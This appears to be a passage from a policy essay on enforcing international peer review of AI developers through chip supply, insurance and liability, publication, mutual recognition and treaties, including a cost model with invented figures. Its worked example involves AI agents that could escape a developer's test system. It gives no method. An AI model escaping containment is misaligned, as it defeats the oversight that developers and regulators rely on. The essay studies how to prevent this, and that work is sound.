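Restricting the supply of chips would be a powerful but clumsy way to enforce peer review. The United States already restricts chip exports to China because of national rivalry, so the Chinese government would probably see a new safety condition as another excuse. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report.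 This rivalry is the wrong starting point for a system that needs Chinese developers to trust it. A chip embargo also gives China more reason to make its own chips, which would eventually make the threat ineffective.

A developer might not believe a threat to cut off its computing over one rejected finding, because the penalty would be so drastic. WANO has the same problem with expulsion. Cloud companies could apply smaller penalties, such as limiting a developer's computing for a month. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI themselves, so they could hardly be neutral enforcers. Belfield also accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms let developers do the same work with far fewer chips.

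### Insurers and courts

Insurance works across borders more easily than regulation, since an insurer in London can charge a developer in California more after a bad review. In nuclear power, American insurers sent their own engineers to inspect plants and suggest improvements. In a blog post comparing the two industries, Reddy explains that this would be hard to repeat for AI because models change quickly and there is no record of catastrophes to estimate the risk from, whereas reactor designs changed slowly and past incidents gave insurers data. It is also harder to prove that a model caused a particular harm when several people acted in between. Reddy thinks insurers would do better to assess a company's overall practices than its individual models, and a peer review would give them roughly that assessment.

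*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry some legal weight in the United States, because a court can find a company negligent for failing to take reasonable precautions even if nobody else in the industry took them. Its example is a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Few tugs carried one, but a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo, and the court held that the tugboat should have had one.

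A written finding from expert reviewers could be very damaging in such a case, because the developer could no longer claim that it had not known about the risk. The report might even estimate what the repair would have cost. That should make companies less willing to reject cheap recommendations, but it might also make them refuse the review or ask the reviewers to put nothing in writing. A law could protect companies from liability if they fix a fault promptly, but not if they ignore it. The European Union, however, abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025.

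### Publishing what reviewers find

Publishing reviews would make a bad one more damaging in every country at once, because customers, investors and foreign regulators could all read it. ICAO publishes how well each country does in its audits. But WANO's leaders had good reason to fear that people say less when their words could become public, and some AI findings would help criminals. According to AISI, Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they test models but withhold dangerous details, such as ways around a model's safeguards.

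A review body could also keep a serious finding confidential for, say, six months and publish a short notice only if the developer had not dealt with it by then. The notice might say only that the developer had missed the deadline for dealing with a serious finding about the security of its internal agents. Developers could then keep their faults private by fixing them, so their staff would have less reason to hide them from reviewers. Developers would argue about whether a partial fix was good enough, so the review body would need an independent panel to decide.

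### Regulators that rely on one another

If regulators in 30 countries agreed to accept the same review, a developer that sells in all of them would save a lot of work by cooperating, and a bad result would follow it into every market. The rules already overlap somewhat. The French organisation CeSIA compared the OECD's questions with the European Union's requirements and found that 80 per cent of the questions touched on something that European rules cover, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. But only 58 per cent of those, or a little under half of all the questions, had strong or partial alignment.

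Aviation also shows the danger of relying on one regulator. The FAA let Boeing's own staff do much of the checking of the 737 MAX, and foreign regulators largely relied on the FAA's approval, so its mistake spread around the world. Two crashes killed 346 people. Foreign regulators had kept the power to ground the aircraft themselves, however, and after the second crash, in March 2019, China and the European Union did so before the United States. AI regulators would also need to keep the power to act alone, especially if most of them depended on a single American review.

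### One rejected finding

Suppose reviewers find that a developer's agents could escape from the closed system where it tests them. Rebuilding the system would delay a new model by two months, and the delay would cost the developer $300 million, which is C in the simple model. All the figures in this example are invented. The developer rebuilds the system only if C is less than p × L + I + S, where p × L is the expected loss from an authority's action, I is the extra cost of insurance and S is the loss of standing.

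The developer's home regulator rarely intervenes, so p is 0.01, and a blocked release would mean a loss of 2,000. No insurer uses the review, so insurance adds 0, and embarrassment among peers adds 20. The expected loss from ignoring the reviewers is therefore 0.01 × 2,000 + 0 + 20 = 40, and the developer rejects the finding. Each row of the table changes one thing from this starting point.

| Substitute | What changes | Cost of ignoring the finding | More than 300? |
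|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 40 | No |
| Home licence that depends on the repair | p rises from 0.01 to 0.5 | 1,020 | Yes |
| One large foreign market | Adds a 0.15 chance of losing 1,500 | 265 | No |
| Supply of advanced chips | Adds a 0.02 chance of losing 10,000 | 240 | No |
| Insurance and liability | I rises from 0 to 70 | 110 | No |
| Publication | S rises from 20 to 100 | 120 | No |
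| Mutual recognition | Other markets follow the foreign one, so the loss there rises from 1,500 to 3,000 | 490 | Yes |

A chip ban would cost the developer far more than anything else in the table, but it adds less pressure than the foreign market because the developer thinks a ban is unlikely. Publication and the foreign market each fall short alone, but together they raise the cost of ignoring the finding to 345, which is enough.

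The table also assumes that fixing the problem removes the risk of punishment. If a foreign regulator, like the US government, intervened unpredictably and might restrict the model even after a fix, it would add much less pressure than the table shows.

A rule that bound every developer would also lower C, because no developer would lose customers to a rival that skipped the repair. If lost customers accounted for 200 of the 300, any one of the substitutes in the table would be enough. But an American developer will not count on this saving unless it thinks Chinese developers face the same rule.

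### Learning, false comfort and treaties

Some people would set up a voluntary global body even if it had no force. WANO's early record supports them, because the worst reactors improved greatly even though it could punish nobody. An AI body could circulate warnings about how agents had escaped from test systems, and most developers would want to fix the same weaknesses in their own. This would take few resources and wouldn't require the United States and China to agree on much. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*), so even they seem to see some value in exchanging information.

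The benefits would be smaller than in nuclear power if companies didn't share their most useful lessons with competitors. The benefits would probably be largest for problems that every developer wants to solve, such as criminals stealing models, and smallest for risks that mainly fall on other people.

Critics worry that such a body would make the public feel safer than it is and give politicians an excuse to postpone laws. Some of the nuclear and chemical evidence supports them. Japan left severe accident measures voluntary at the industry's urging, and Responsible Care attracted chemical companies that were dirtier than average. The OECD states that appearing on its list is not an endorsement or proof that a company follows the code, but the company's customers may not read that disclaimer. Bogen and colleagues warn that people could come to see the reports as a public relations exercise.

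Voluntary schemes don't always delay law, though. ICAO's audits began as voluntary and became compulsory three years later, and the experience of running them must have made the change easier. A global AI body could lower the risk of false comfort by publishing which developers had refused a review and which had serious findings overdue. If it published only a list of members, the critics would have a strong case.

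Others think only a treaty would be enough, because a developer or government will not accept a damaging delay if it suspects that a foreign rival is secretly continuing its work. Peer inspections can't settle that suspicion, because a company that wanted to cheat would not show inspectors the project. Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms to slow* that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight.

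*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could make more cooperation possible by giving each country more confidence that the other was keeping its commitments. The two governments are still far from this. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Belfield points out that the nuclear inspection system took decades to build, and that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

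Peer review probably could not enforce a limit on how fast companies develop AI, as supporters of a treaty argue, but a treaty would not make peer review redundant. Treaty inspectors can count chips and look for undeclared training runs, much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. They would be unlikely to notice that a developer's safety staff had stopped reading the logs, or that its managers no longer wanted to hear bad news.
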